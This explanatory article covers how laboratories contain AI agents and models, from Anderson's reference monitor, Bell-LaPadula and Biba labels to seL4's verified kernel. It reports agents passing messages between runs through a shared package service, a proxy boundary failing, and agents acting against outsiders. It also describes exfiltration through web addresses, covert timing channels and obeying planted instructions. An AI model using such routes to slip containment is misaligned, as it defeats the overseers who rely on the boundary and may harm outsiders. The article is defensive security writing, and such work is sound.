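# Isolating AI research code and experiments: security kernels, sandboxes, hardware enclaves and secure facilities

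## What is being isolated, and from what?

In AI research, isolation means running code or models that nobody has yet cleared for real use in a place where their mistakes cannot affect anything important. Laboratories can do this with software barriers, special processors, separate networks or guarded buildings. Most of these methods predate the need to isolate AI. The shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s had to keep one user's faulty program out of another user's files, and intelligence agencies had long kept documents from people who had no need to read them. AI laboratories have to contain models that, unlike a faulty program, can write new code, try it, and look for a way around whatever stopped them.

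### Components without their safeguards

An *experimental component* is research code, an unreleased model or an agent under test that nobody has cleared to act on real systems. Research code changes from day to day, uses packages written by strangers, and tends to get less review than a product would. An unreleased model is harder to judge by inspection because it consists of numbers rather than readable instructions, so its makers learn what it does largely by running it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff saw failures that existing tests had missed during limited internal use of such a model, and the company paused access. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command.

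Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that block traffic that looks dangerous. Testers often switch the classifiers off. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had done this to estimate the most its models could do in cyber operations. With a classifier running, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the classifier blocked its output. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, also describes tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet.

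Training poses a different difficulty because some safeguards do not exist yet. A model learns to refuse during training, so a half-trained model may not refuse reliably. Monitoring can also lag. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

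The protection therefore has to come from the environment around the model. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Testers can justify removing a filter that blocks actions, because it changes the score they are trying to measure, but a monitor that only observes can stay on because it leaves the score unchanged.

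### Production authority

*Production authority* is the power to change or reach systems that matter outside the experiment. It takes several forms.

- **Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is calling.
- **Live networks** are connections to the internet or to the company's working machines.
- **Customer data** covers whatever users have entrusted to the company.
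- **Model weights** are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* notes how much money goes into producing them, which makes them worth stealing. Whoever holds a copy can run the model with no filter at all.
- **Release pipelines** are the automated steps that build, check and publish software to users. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, on the company's practice in 2024, reports that several people had to approve infrastructure changes there.

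A program can easily use one form of authority to gain another. For example, a credential for a storage service may open a file that contains a credential for the release pipeline. Authority also outlasts the machine that used it, because unplugging a computer does not cancel the tokens that a program on it copied elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 doubted that isolating a single host would stop an agent that can reach several connected services.

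### Inward, outward and sideways

Harm can cross an experiment's boundary in three directions. *Inward* harm comes from outsiders, such as someone trying to steal the model weights or alter the training code. *Outward* harm comes from the experiment, for example when an agent uses a credential it finds or changes a system it wasn't asked to touch. *Sideways* harm passes between experiments, as when one run reads another's answers, overwrites its files or leaves it instructions.

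Sideways harm, between runs, sounds the mildest and is easy to neglect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, though it deliberately lets them delegate work for some tasks. Contact between runs spoils the measurement because a score no longer reflects only one agent's work. It also lets one run's discovery spread to the others. For example, if one run in a thousand finds a flaw in a shared service, about one run in a batch of a thousand can use it when the runs are isolated, but all of them can when they communicate.

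Conventional computer security developed mainly to prevent inward harm. In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices for addressing outward harm. As the National Law Review explains, the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed. If an agent reads and obeys text planted by an attacker (prompt injection), the agencies count the resulting action as instructed and exclude it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot.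 Whether someone instructed the action matters to an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted, but much less to the engineer who builds the barrier, because the barrier has to stop the same forbidden connection from leaving the cluster in both cases.

The direction does matter to that engineer, because a mechanism that works well in one direction may do nothing in another. A typical firewall blocks connections opened from outside but allows those opened from inside, so it hinders an outside attacker but not an agent running inside. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if someone steals the disk, but a program with permission to load the model still receives them in readable form. A *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, protects the machine underneath it but does not control what the code does over a connection that the operators left open. This happened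 to AISI in 2026, when, according to Scientific American, agents acted against outsiders without breaking out of any sandbox. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and wrongly assumed that the agents would keep to their task.

Protection against outward harm can likewise leave runs able to communicate with each other. OpenAI's technical report on its July incident lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The list does not include messages between runs, which agents did send through a package service that they all shared.

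### Three things called an enclave

The word "enclave" can be confusing because it has three meanings. Chip designers use it for an execution environment whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the machine. Network administrators use it for a group of computers under one security policy, with few, controlled links to other networks. It can also loosely mean a guarded room or building, such as a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), which the US government accredits for handling compartmented intelligence. "Hardware enclave", "isolated network" and "secure facility" are clearer terms.

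These forms of isolation protect against different threats. A hardware enclave mainly protects what is inside it from outsiders. It can keep a machine's own administrator from reading the weights in memory, but code inside the enclave may still send out whatever its connections allow. An isolated network can stop traffic in both directions at its links, but by itself it does little to keep two runs inside it apart. A secure facility controls who enters and what they carry out, but it does not contain an agent running on its computers if they have an ordinary internet connection. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's promise to test a model "in a secure enclave" unless the company says which of these it means.

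### An example cluster

The discussion below uses an imaginary cluster that runs a thousand agents at once, each on its own programming task in its own sandbox. A *package mirror* keeps local copies of public software packages, so that agents can install what they need without contacting the public registries. A *log collector* records what each agent does. A store holds the model weights, and a release pipeline delivers finished models to customers. The design resembles the research environment in OpenAI's report, where each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and internal mirrors replaced direct contact with public registries.

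The cluster also needs serving machines, which load the weights and compute the model's replies. An agent's commands run in its sandbox, but the model that chooses those commands runs on the serving machines. Only text has to pass between the two, so the sandbox does not need a copy of the weights.

| Connection | Does the experiment need it? | What it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Run to package mirror | Yes | Downloading approved packages, no uploading |
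| Package mirror to public registries | Yes, for the mirror only | Fetching packages from listed addresses |
| Run to log collector | Yes | Adding records, no reading or deleting |
| Run to serving machines | Yes | Text in both directions |
| Serving machines to weight store | Yes, for the servers only | Reading the model under test |
| Run to weight store | No | Nothing |
| Run to release pipeline | No | Nothing |
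| Run to another run | Only in tasks designed for several agents | Messages within that task |
| Run to the internet | No, since the mirror supplies the packages | Nothing |

The table applies a rule called *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974 in a paper on Multics, an early shared computer system. As quoted in Seamons's course slides, the rule is that every program should run with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included it in a short list of design principles that engineers still use. The rule limits the damage a program can do if it misbehaves, though it doesn't prevent the misbehavior.

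How long a permission lasts matters as much as its scope. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that an operator can quickly revoke, and OpenAI has been cutting back "standing privileges", which are permissions that last even when no job is using them. In the example, a run's permission to use the mirror should expire when the run ends, so that an agent can't save its token and use it later.

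Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A payroll program has a fixed job, so its designer can list the files it needs. An agent with an open-ended task may have a plausible use for almost any package or website, so someone must decide in advance how much usefulness to give up. That decision also depends on the purpose of the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Least privilege alone could not have ruled out that access, because the test as AISI defined it required it.

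Permissions also combine. Each run must be able to contact the mirror, and the mirror must be able to contact the internet. Together, these links give every run a path to the outside world that stays closed only while the mirror's software blocks everything except packages. The mirror can also connect runs to each other. A thousand runs make 499,500 possible pairs, and a single shared service where runs can leave text connects all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, *least common mechanism*, which is that designers should minimize the mechanisms that many users share and depend on.

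### What the boundary rests on

The *boundary* is the set of mechanisms that every interaction between an experiment and the rest of the world must pass through. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. "Trusted" here means relied on, wisely or not. In the example cluster, the trusted computing base includes the processors, the software that separates the sandboxes, the network rules and the service that issues credentials. It excludes the agents, because the boundary is supposed to hold whatever they do.

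The package mirror also belongs to the trusted computing base, even if people think of it as a convenience rather than a security device, because a flaw in it could open a route to the internet. So does any program that reads what the agents write, such as the log collector, because a crafted message might exploit a bug in it. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for such software, and has designed its network controls so that one compromised service should not by itself give access to the internet.

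These dependencies can be stated as a *containment guarantee*, a claim that a specified property holds against a specified adversary under specified assumptions. For the cluster, the guarantee might be that no run can send data outside, even if an expert attacker wrote its code, provided that the sandbox software and the mirror have no exploitable flaw and the network rules are set as intended. Each part can fail separately. The property covers only data leaving the cluster, so it doesn't rule out messages between runs inside the cluster. Assuming a weaker adversary, such as a buggy script, would make the guarantee easier to meet but less useful.

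Calling a system "isolated" does not specify the property guaranteed, the adversary or the assumptions. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through an internal proxy. Read as a guarantee, this description states a property (no traffic except package installation) but no adversary, and it leaves unstated the assumption that the proxy could not be made to do anything else. That assumption was false, and the proxy was the boundary that failed in July. The American agencies have since been explicit about the adversary. According to the National Law Review, they ask laboratories to build controls that anticipate agents that will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A guarantee that assumed only careless code needs a new argument to cover such agents.

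## What must a security kernel do to be trusted?

The guarantee for the example cluster depends on software that blocks every forbidden request, including requests from code written to defeat it. The US Air Force needed such software in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. Without it, the Air Force had to buy separate machines or clear every user for the most secret file on the system. A panel of specialists guessed that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 percent.

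*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents and had dismissed deliberate attack by a user as unrealistic. Its panel worried most about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines don't protect against someone who already has access. An agent in a sandbox is in much the same position, since it has permission to run code.

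### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, an abstract checkpoint between programs and everything they use. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. A *security kernel* is the hardware and software that implement the monitor on a real machine. It must be tamperproof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

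A security kernel must resist tampering, because a program that can rewrite the kernel can make it approve any request. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes attackers who temporarily replace parts of the operating system or target the file that lists authorized users. The protection therefore has to cover the kernel's data as well as its code. In the example cluster, an agent that could edit the list of permitted network addresses would not need to find a flaw in the network software to reach a forbidden address.

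A gap in the checking is easier to overlook. The Honeywell 635 had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to use a disk or printer, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which did most of its work with the memory checks off. An attacker who could not reach another user's memory directly could try to make GCOS do it. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other requirements itself. GCOS and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

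A security kernel should be small because testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. The "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers of the period had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. Anderson pointed out that the owners would have learned little from a failed attempt, since the team might have missed something. A laboratory faces the same limit when it asks a model to escape from its sandbox and the model fails. Stronger confidence requires examining every path through the code, which people can do only when there is little of it.

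Even a perfect reference monitor would rest on assumptions. Anderson assumed that another mechanism identifies each user, physical security protects the machine and its disks, nobody interferes with the communication lines, and the hardware works properly. The tools that build the kernel matter too, because a compiler with a hidden "trap door" could insert one into the finished program. The panel wanted cleared staff to write the kernel in a secure environment, using certified compilers or ones whose output could be checked independently.

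### One request, from call to decision

Suppose a program written by an agent tries to add a line to a file. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, divides such a request into a *subject* (the program), an *operation* (writing) and an *object* (the file). A typical kernel handles the request as follows.

1. The program states the file's name and the operation it wants, then executes a special instruction called a system call. The processor switches to a privileged mode and jumps to an address that the kernel chose in advance, so the program can't enter at a point beyond the check.
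2. The kernel identifies the subject from its own record of which program was running. It does not rely on anything the program claims about itself.
3. The kernel copies the name into its own memory. Without the copy, another part of the program could change the name after the check and before the write.
4. The kernel finds the object with that name and looks up the rules that apply to it.
5. The kernel compares the request with the rules. Anderson pictured these as an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in each cell. If the cell doesn't include writing, the program gets an error and the file stays as it was.
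6. If the cell does include writing, the kernel opens the file and gives the program a handle, a number that stands for the open file in later calls.

Checking every access is harder than it sounds because programs use handles to read and write files they have opened. Common operating systems such as Linux check a file's permissions when a program opens it, then normally accept the handle until the program closes it. If an operator withdraws permission while the file is open, the program can usually keep writing to it.

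Rechecking the full rules in software at each step would be slow, so Anderson's panel favored hardware that used *descriptors*. A descriptor is a small record of which piece of memory a program may use and how, and the processor checks it every time the program refers to that memory. Multics ran on hardware of this kind. The Burroughs 6700 also had descriptors, but Anderson thought it less suitable because user programs could reach some of them and might alter them.

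### Labels for secrecy and integrity

A list of permissions doesn't stop a program from copying a secret file into a public one if the program may read the first and write to the second. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model for the Air Force that grew to cover this case. The model gives every subject and object a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret, and compares the levels at each access. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) added a similar model for *integrity*, the protection of information from improper change.

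In the rules below, *s* is a subject, *o* is an object, *L* is a secrecy level and *I* is an integrity level.

| Model | *s* may read *o* only if | *s* may write to *o* only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | L(s) ≥ L(o) | L(o) ≥ L(s) |
| Biba (integrity) | I(o) ≥ I(s) | I(s) ≥ I(o) |

The secrecy rule for reading stops a program from reading files classified above its own level. The rule for writing, known as the *\*-property* or "star property", lets a secret program write to a top secret file but not to a public notice. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, explains that Bell and LaPadula introduced it because a malicious program might copy secret material into a container with a lower label. The model also lets people work at a level below their clearance. Someone with a secret clearance can therefore still write a public notice by working at the public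 level, where the programs they run can't read anything secret.

The two secrecy rules together give a guarantee about any chain of programs. If program s₁ reads object o₁ and writes to o₂, and program s₂ then reads o₂ and writes to o₃, the rules require

L(o₁) ≤ L(s₁) ≤ L(o₂) ≤ L(s₂) ≤ L(o₃).

As long as the labels stay fixed, information can only stay at its level or move up, no matter how many programs cooperate. The kernel can enforce this without analyzing what the programs do, which is very useful when a model has written them.

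The integrity rules reverse the inequalities. The rule for writing prevents direct sabotage, such as an unreviewed program changing the release pipeline. The rule for reading prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program loads and runs a malicious subroutine. Biba also proved the corresponding result for chains, that information passing along them can only stay at its integrity level or move down.

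Biba also considered a more flexible "low-water mark" policy, under which a subject may read anything but drops to the lowest integrity level it has read. An agent would lose its high integrity level as soon as it opened an untrusted web page. Biba judged the policy impractical because a program could, halfway through its work, lose access to files it needed, and only a restart would restore that access. A "ring" policy kept the restriction on writing but dropped the one on reading, so each program had to check whatever it read.

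### The rules applied to the cluster

Suppose one agent in the example cluster has to find out why a model gives strange answers. Its operators let it read the model's weights, which ordinary runs can't do. The example uses only two secrecy levels, public and secret, and two integrity levels, low and high. The agent works at the secret level because it reads the weights, and its integrity is low because nobody has reviewed its code.

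| Object | Secrecy | Integrity | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Secret | High | Yes | No, by the integrity rule |
| Agent's own files | Secret | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | Public | Low | Yes, if it sends nothing | No, by the secrecy rule |
| Release pipeline | Secret | High | Yes | No, by the integrity rule |

Each model blocks a write that the other allows. The integrity rules would let the agent write to the internet, since both have low integrity, but the secrecy rules forbid it because the agent is secret and the internet is public. The secrecy rules would let the agent write to the release pipeline, which handles weights and is also secret, but the integrity rules forbid it because the pipeline's integrity level is higher than the agent's.

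The table shows only the maximum access allowed. An ordinary permission list can restrict access further, for example by denying the agent any access to the pipeline, in keeping with the principle of least privilege.

Reading from the internet is also riskier than it looks in the table, because a browser has to send an address to fetch a web page, and an agent can put any data it has into that address. Under the secrecy rules, the request counts as a write to a public place. A package mirror that fetches packages on demand has the same problem, because the choice of package carries information out of the cluster. If the operators fill the mirror in advance, packages move up from public to secret and nothing has to go back out.

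With only these levels, runs at the same level could still write to one another's files. Military labels prevent this by adding *compartments*. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains the resulting ordering, called a lattice. One label ranks at or above another only if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. If every run has its own compartment, no run's label ranks above another's, so no run can read or write another's files. Every run can then read a secret mirror that has no compartments, but none can write to it. A log collector whose label includes all the compartments can accept records from every run, but no run can read it.

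However, the rules would make the cluster useless if they were applied without exception. The agent could never send its report to a colleague working at the public level. A correction it wrote could never reach the release pipeline, even if an engineer had checked every line. A high-integrity monitor could not read the log, because agents wrote the text in it. Even a finished model could not answer customers, because the machine computing its answers has read the secret weights.

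Real systems therefore include *trusted subjects*, which are allowed to break specified rules. In Rushby's restatement, the \*-property applies only to untrusted subjects. Biba lists several Multics services that needed special privileges, including the printing service and the one security officers used. In the cluster, a reviewer might lower the secrecy of a report or raise the integrity of a correction. The guarantee about chains stops at each exception, because the judgment of a person or program, rather than the kernel, determines what gets through. Each exception also enlarges the trusted computing base.

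Changing labels can expose data as fully as breaking an access rule. McLean (1987) described an imaginary "System Z", which answers any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level and then granting access. Every state of System Z satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, yet the system protects nothing. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids relabeling. McLean answered that one of the model's own rules for Multics allowed it, and that a model without any relabeling would be too restrictive to use. On the cluster, the command that relabels a file therefore needs as much protection as the internet connection.

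### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Biba proposed using *capabilities* to limit what each trusted subject can do. The printing service, for example, would get only the special operations it needed for printing. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. The kernel keeps these tickets where programs can't alter them or make their own.

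Capabilities can express the same access matrix as permission lists. A permission list stores a column of the matrix with each object, recording who may use it, while a capability system stores a row with each subject, recording what it may use. In practice, a program using permission lists asks for an object by name, but one using capabilities must present a ticket for it.

Norm Hardy showed why this matters in a 1988 article, "The Confused Deputy". A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. It let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

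The access check worked as designed, because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. But the compiler acted partly for itself and partly for the user, and nothing in its request showed whose authority it was using. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would have used that ticket to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a ticket for it.

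GCOS was a confused deputy on a larger scale. Anderson had observed that in most systems an operating-system service could not identify its caller, so it could not check whether a request was valid for that caller. The cluster's package mirror would also become a confused deputy if it fetched from any address an agent supplied.

Capabilities have weaknesses of their own. A program may be able to pass its tickets on, so it can be hard to list everything that can reach an object, and the kernel needs extra machinery to cancel a ticket once copies exist. Capabilities also don't stop a program from misusing authority it legitimately holds. If an agent has tickets for both a secret file and an outgoing connection, it can copy the file to the connection, perhaps because a planted instruction told it to. Whoever hands out the tickets has to avoid giving an agent both.

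### Separation kernels

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), John Rushby argued that trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the kernel's rules, undermined the case for the usual kind of security kernel. If the important decisions happen in those programs, proving that the kernel enforces its rules doesn't prove that the whole system is secure. He proposed a *separation kernel*, which makes one machine behave like several separate ones. Each partition has its own memory and devices, and information passes between partitions only through channels the designers set up in advance.

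Such a kernel needs no concept of users, files or secrecy levels, so it can be very small. Rushby also suggested that designers verify it by imagining all the permitted lines cut and then proving that nothing in one partition can affect any other. If the proof succeeds, the permitted lines were the only connections.

In the example cluster, each run, the mirror and the log collector would have their own partitions, and the permitted connections would be the lines between them. A separation kernel does not check what travels along a line. If results have to leave, a program called a guard inspects them from its own partition. The guard is still a trusted exception, but its connections are few and known, so engineers can analyze it without analyzing the rest of the cluster.

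Anderson's panel had considered a similar "shared machine" design in 1972, in which each user would run a separate operating system on a virtual machine. Anderson saw restricted sharing as its main limitation, so it better suited users who needed to share hardware but not data. It therefore suits a thousand separate tests far better than an office, where people need to share data. Partitions on the same processor can still affect each other's timing, and a program could exploit this as a covert channel.

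### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, gives a personal account of how it came about. The first published draft, in May 1982, had a powder-blue cover, and the final draft of August 1983 had the orange one that gave the "Orange Book" its name. The criteria sorted computer systems into classes:

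| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files |
| C2 | Finer control, with a record of each user's actions |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users can't override |
| B2 | A structured design, with a search for covert channels |
| B3 | A small kernel that meets the reference monitor's requirements |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification and verification of the design |

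A system at A1, the highest level, had no more protective functions than a B3 system, but its evaluators had stronger evidence that those functions worked.

Few products earned an A1 rating. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first, in the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a kernel for its VAX computers, also aiming for A1, but canceled it in 1990 before putting it on sale. Many commercial vendors settled for C2, which did not require labels. An international scheme called the Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book.

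The features of systems that handle several secrecy levels at once never reached commercial products, largely because of cost. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) explains that these systems were expensive to develop and had few potential customers. Military customers often didn't get the security they wanted either.

High assurance is also hard to maintain when a system changes quickly. An evaluation applies to a particular version, and a later change to the kernel can invalidate part of the evidence. Anderson had already warned that a vendor's next update could introduce a new security problem, because so much of an ordinary operating system was highly privileged. Buyers usually had to choose between a carefully evaluated system and the newest hardware and software. Machine-checked proofs have since made some of the evidence more rigorous, but engineers still have to update them as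 the code changes. The choice is especially difficult for AI laboratories, because the drivers and network software for their processors are large, privileged and frequently updated.

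## What has been proved about real kernels, and on what assumptions?

The Orange Book's highest class required a verified design, but programmers could still make mistakes when they turned that design into code. In 2009 a team in Sydney addressed this problem for seL4 by proving that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which handles only a few basic jobs, such as memory, messages, interrupts and access control, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It controls access with capabilities. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) said they believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

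### What the 2009 proof established

The specification describes the effect of every call a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it. The C code *refines* the specification if everything the code can do is something the specification allows:

behaviors(C code) ⊆ behaviors(specification).

Scheduling is a simple example of refinement. The specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, or none. The C code is stricter and picks the ready program with the highest priority. This is a valid refinement because the specification allows that choice. It would not be valid if a bug made the code pick a program that was waiting for a message.

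The proof has to cover every possible sequence of events, and it does so one event at a time.

1. The team defined a relation *R* that links each state of the C program to the abstract state it represents. For example, the code stores capabilities in a linked list, which represents a tree in the specification.
2. They took any two states linked by *R* and any event, such as a system call or an interrupt.
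3. They showed that, whatever state the code reaches, the specification allows a step to a state that *R* links to it.
4. The new states are again linked by *R*, so the same argument covers the next event, and the one after that.

People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The mathematical model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can reach, so the result holds for buggy and malicious programs, including code written by an agent that is trying to escape. If the assumptions hold, no system call can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

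| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof, with its libraries | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |

The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4. It did not cover the assembly or the C code that starts the kernel, which is about 1,200 lines.

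Students using the kernel and another team starting to move it to a different processor had already exposed 16 defects in the code. Verification then found another 144. Most of these were simple slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work to verify. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. A new kind of single-use capability added less than 5 percent to the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke conditions that the rest of the proof relied on. A laboratory could do this work for a small kernel that rarely changes, but it would hardly be practical for the drivers of its AI processors.

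The proof also can't show that the specification describes what users want. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) reports that nobody has yet fully proved that the specification matches the kernel's reference manual. The gap matters most for calls that wait for another program to act, and Sison's group is working on proofs for some of them.

### Integrity

A kernel could follow its specification and still let one program damage another, if the specification allowed it. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues ruled this out by proving two properties. *Integrity* means that a program can change only what the policy lets it change. *Authority confinement* means that a program can't acquire more permissions than the policy gives it. Integrity alone would protect little, because a program could give itself permission to write to a file and then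 write to it.

They proved both properties about the specification, and the 2009 result implies that the C code has them too. The new proof took about ten person-months, while the team estimated that proving the properties directly about the C code would have taken around 25 person-years.

The theorem applies only to programs whose permissions meet certain conditions, such as not having complete control over another program. In the paper's example, a device connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. A large, untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic, and a small "router manager" erases and restarts it whenever the user switches networks. The theorem limits what the Linux router can do, but it doesn't limit the manager, which needs access to both networks. Someone therefore has to check the manager's code separately.

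### Noninterference

Integrity restricts what a program can change but not what it can learn. Secrecy between programs is usually defined as *noninterference*, which requires that one program's private data cannot affect what another program sees.

Suppose a machine has two domains, a run *R* and a log collector *C*, and information may flow from *R* to *C* but not back. The machine is started twice, and the only difference is that a secret bit in *C*'s memory is 0 the first time and 1 the second. *R* runs the same code both times. Noninterference holds if, whatever that code is, *R*'s memory, its registers and the kernel's responses to it are identical in both cases, so *R* cannot learn the bit.

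Write *s* ∼R *t* if *R* sees no difference between machine states *s* and *t*. Let *s′* and *t′* be the states one step later. If the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is, is in the same state in both, the requirement is

if *s* ∼R *t*, then *s′* ∼R *t′*.

If this is true of every step, it is true of any number of steps. The requirement for *C* is weaker because *R* may send it information, so what *C* sees may depend on *R*'s initial contents.

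A kernel can break this rule in ways that are easy to miss. If it returned an error whenever the collector's message queue was full, the collector could signal to *R* by letting the queue fill up or emptying it, even though *R* only ever sends. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that seL4's one-way notifications reveal nothing about the receiver to the sender. It also proves a version of noninterference for the whole kernel, in which the schedule and the passage of time may be visible to a domain but other domains' contents may not.

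The proof also exposed a leak the developers had not considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program deleting its own capability could tell whether another program still held one. The team closed this leak by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of each shared capability where no program can reach it. They also required a fixed schedule for the domains and turned off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must keep checking whether their device needs attention. The work took about 51 person-months.

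### The compiled program

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler correctly translated the kernel's C code into the machine instructions that the processor runs. That was a significant assumption, because one study found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. Anderson had also worried about compilers deliberately altered to insert a hidden trap door.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), removed the assumption that the compiler is correct by checking its output. They used a detailed model of the Arm processor to translate the machine code back into mathematical functions, then put those functions and the C code into a common form. Automated solvers checked that the two matched. The check covered 9,500 lines of C and 11,736 machine instructions.

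If the compiler's output passes the check, the compiler itself no longer has to be trusted. A trap door added to a verified function would make the check fail. The method did not cover the hand-written assembly, and it worked completely only at a lower optimization setting, which made system calls 15 to 20 percent slower.

### What the proofs still assume

The project publishes its remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

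- **Hardware.** The processor must work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Low-level code.** A few hundred lines of assembly must be correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- **Startup.** The boot code must load the kernel properly and put it in a valid initial state.
- **Devices.** No device may use direct memory access (DMA) to overwrite the kernel.
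- **Timing.** The secrecy proof covers information stored in memory and registers, but not what a program can infer from how long something takes.

Direct memory access (DMA) is a particular problem for an AI cluster because network cards and AI processors rely on it for speed. It lets a device read and write memory without the processor's usual checks, so a program that controls the device could make it overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a unit called the IOMMU that restricts which memory each device can reach. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of seL4's verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so a system that uses DMA needs separately verified drivers.

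Timing leaks remain an unsolved problem on most hardware. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 can prevent them, but most current processors lack the features seL4 needs to do so. The group has been working with ETH Zürich on an experimental processor that has those features.

The system also has to be set up correctly. When seL4 starts, it gives all authority to one initial program, which hands out capabilities to the others. If that program mistakenly gives a run access to the weight store, the kernel will allow that access. On some hardware, developers can describe the intended permissions in a special language and use a verified program to set them up, but they still have to choose the right permissions.

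The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in places where they had made assumptions about the hardware or the compiler. These are the project's own findings, but they suggest that an attacker is more likely to find a flaw in the unverified code or the assumptions than in the verified code.

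### Which machines the proofs cover

seL4 runs on many more machines than the proofs cover. The main verified configurations are:

| Processor | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one particular board | Correct code, integrity, confidentiality, compiled program and system setup |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Correct code |
| 64-bit Arm | Correct code, integrity and confidentiality |
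| 64-bit RISC-V | Correct code, integrity, confidentiality and compiled program |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD (x86) | Correct code |

The 64-bit Arm row includes a confidentiality proof that the verification company Proofcraft announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. RISC-V International (2021) announced the check of the compiled program on RISC-V.

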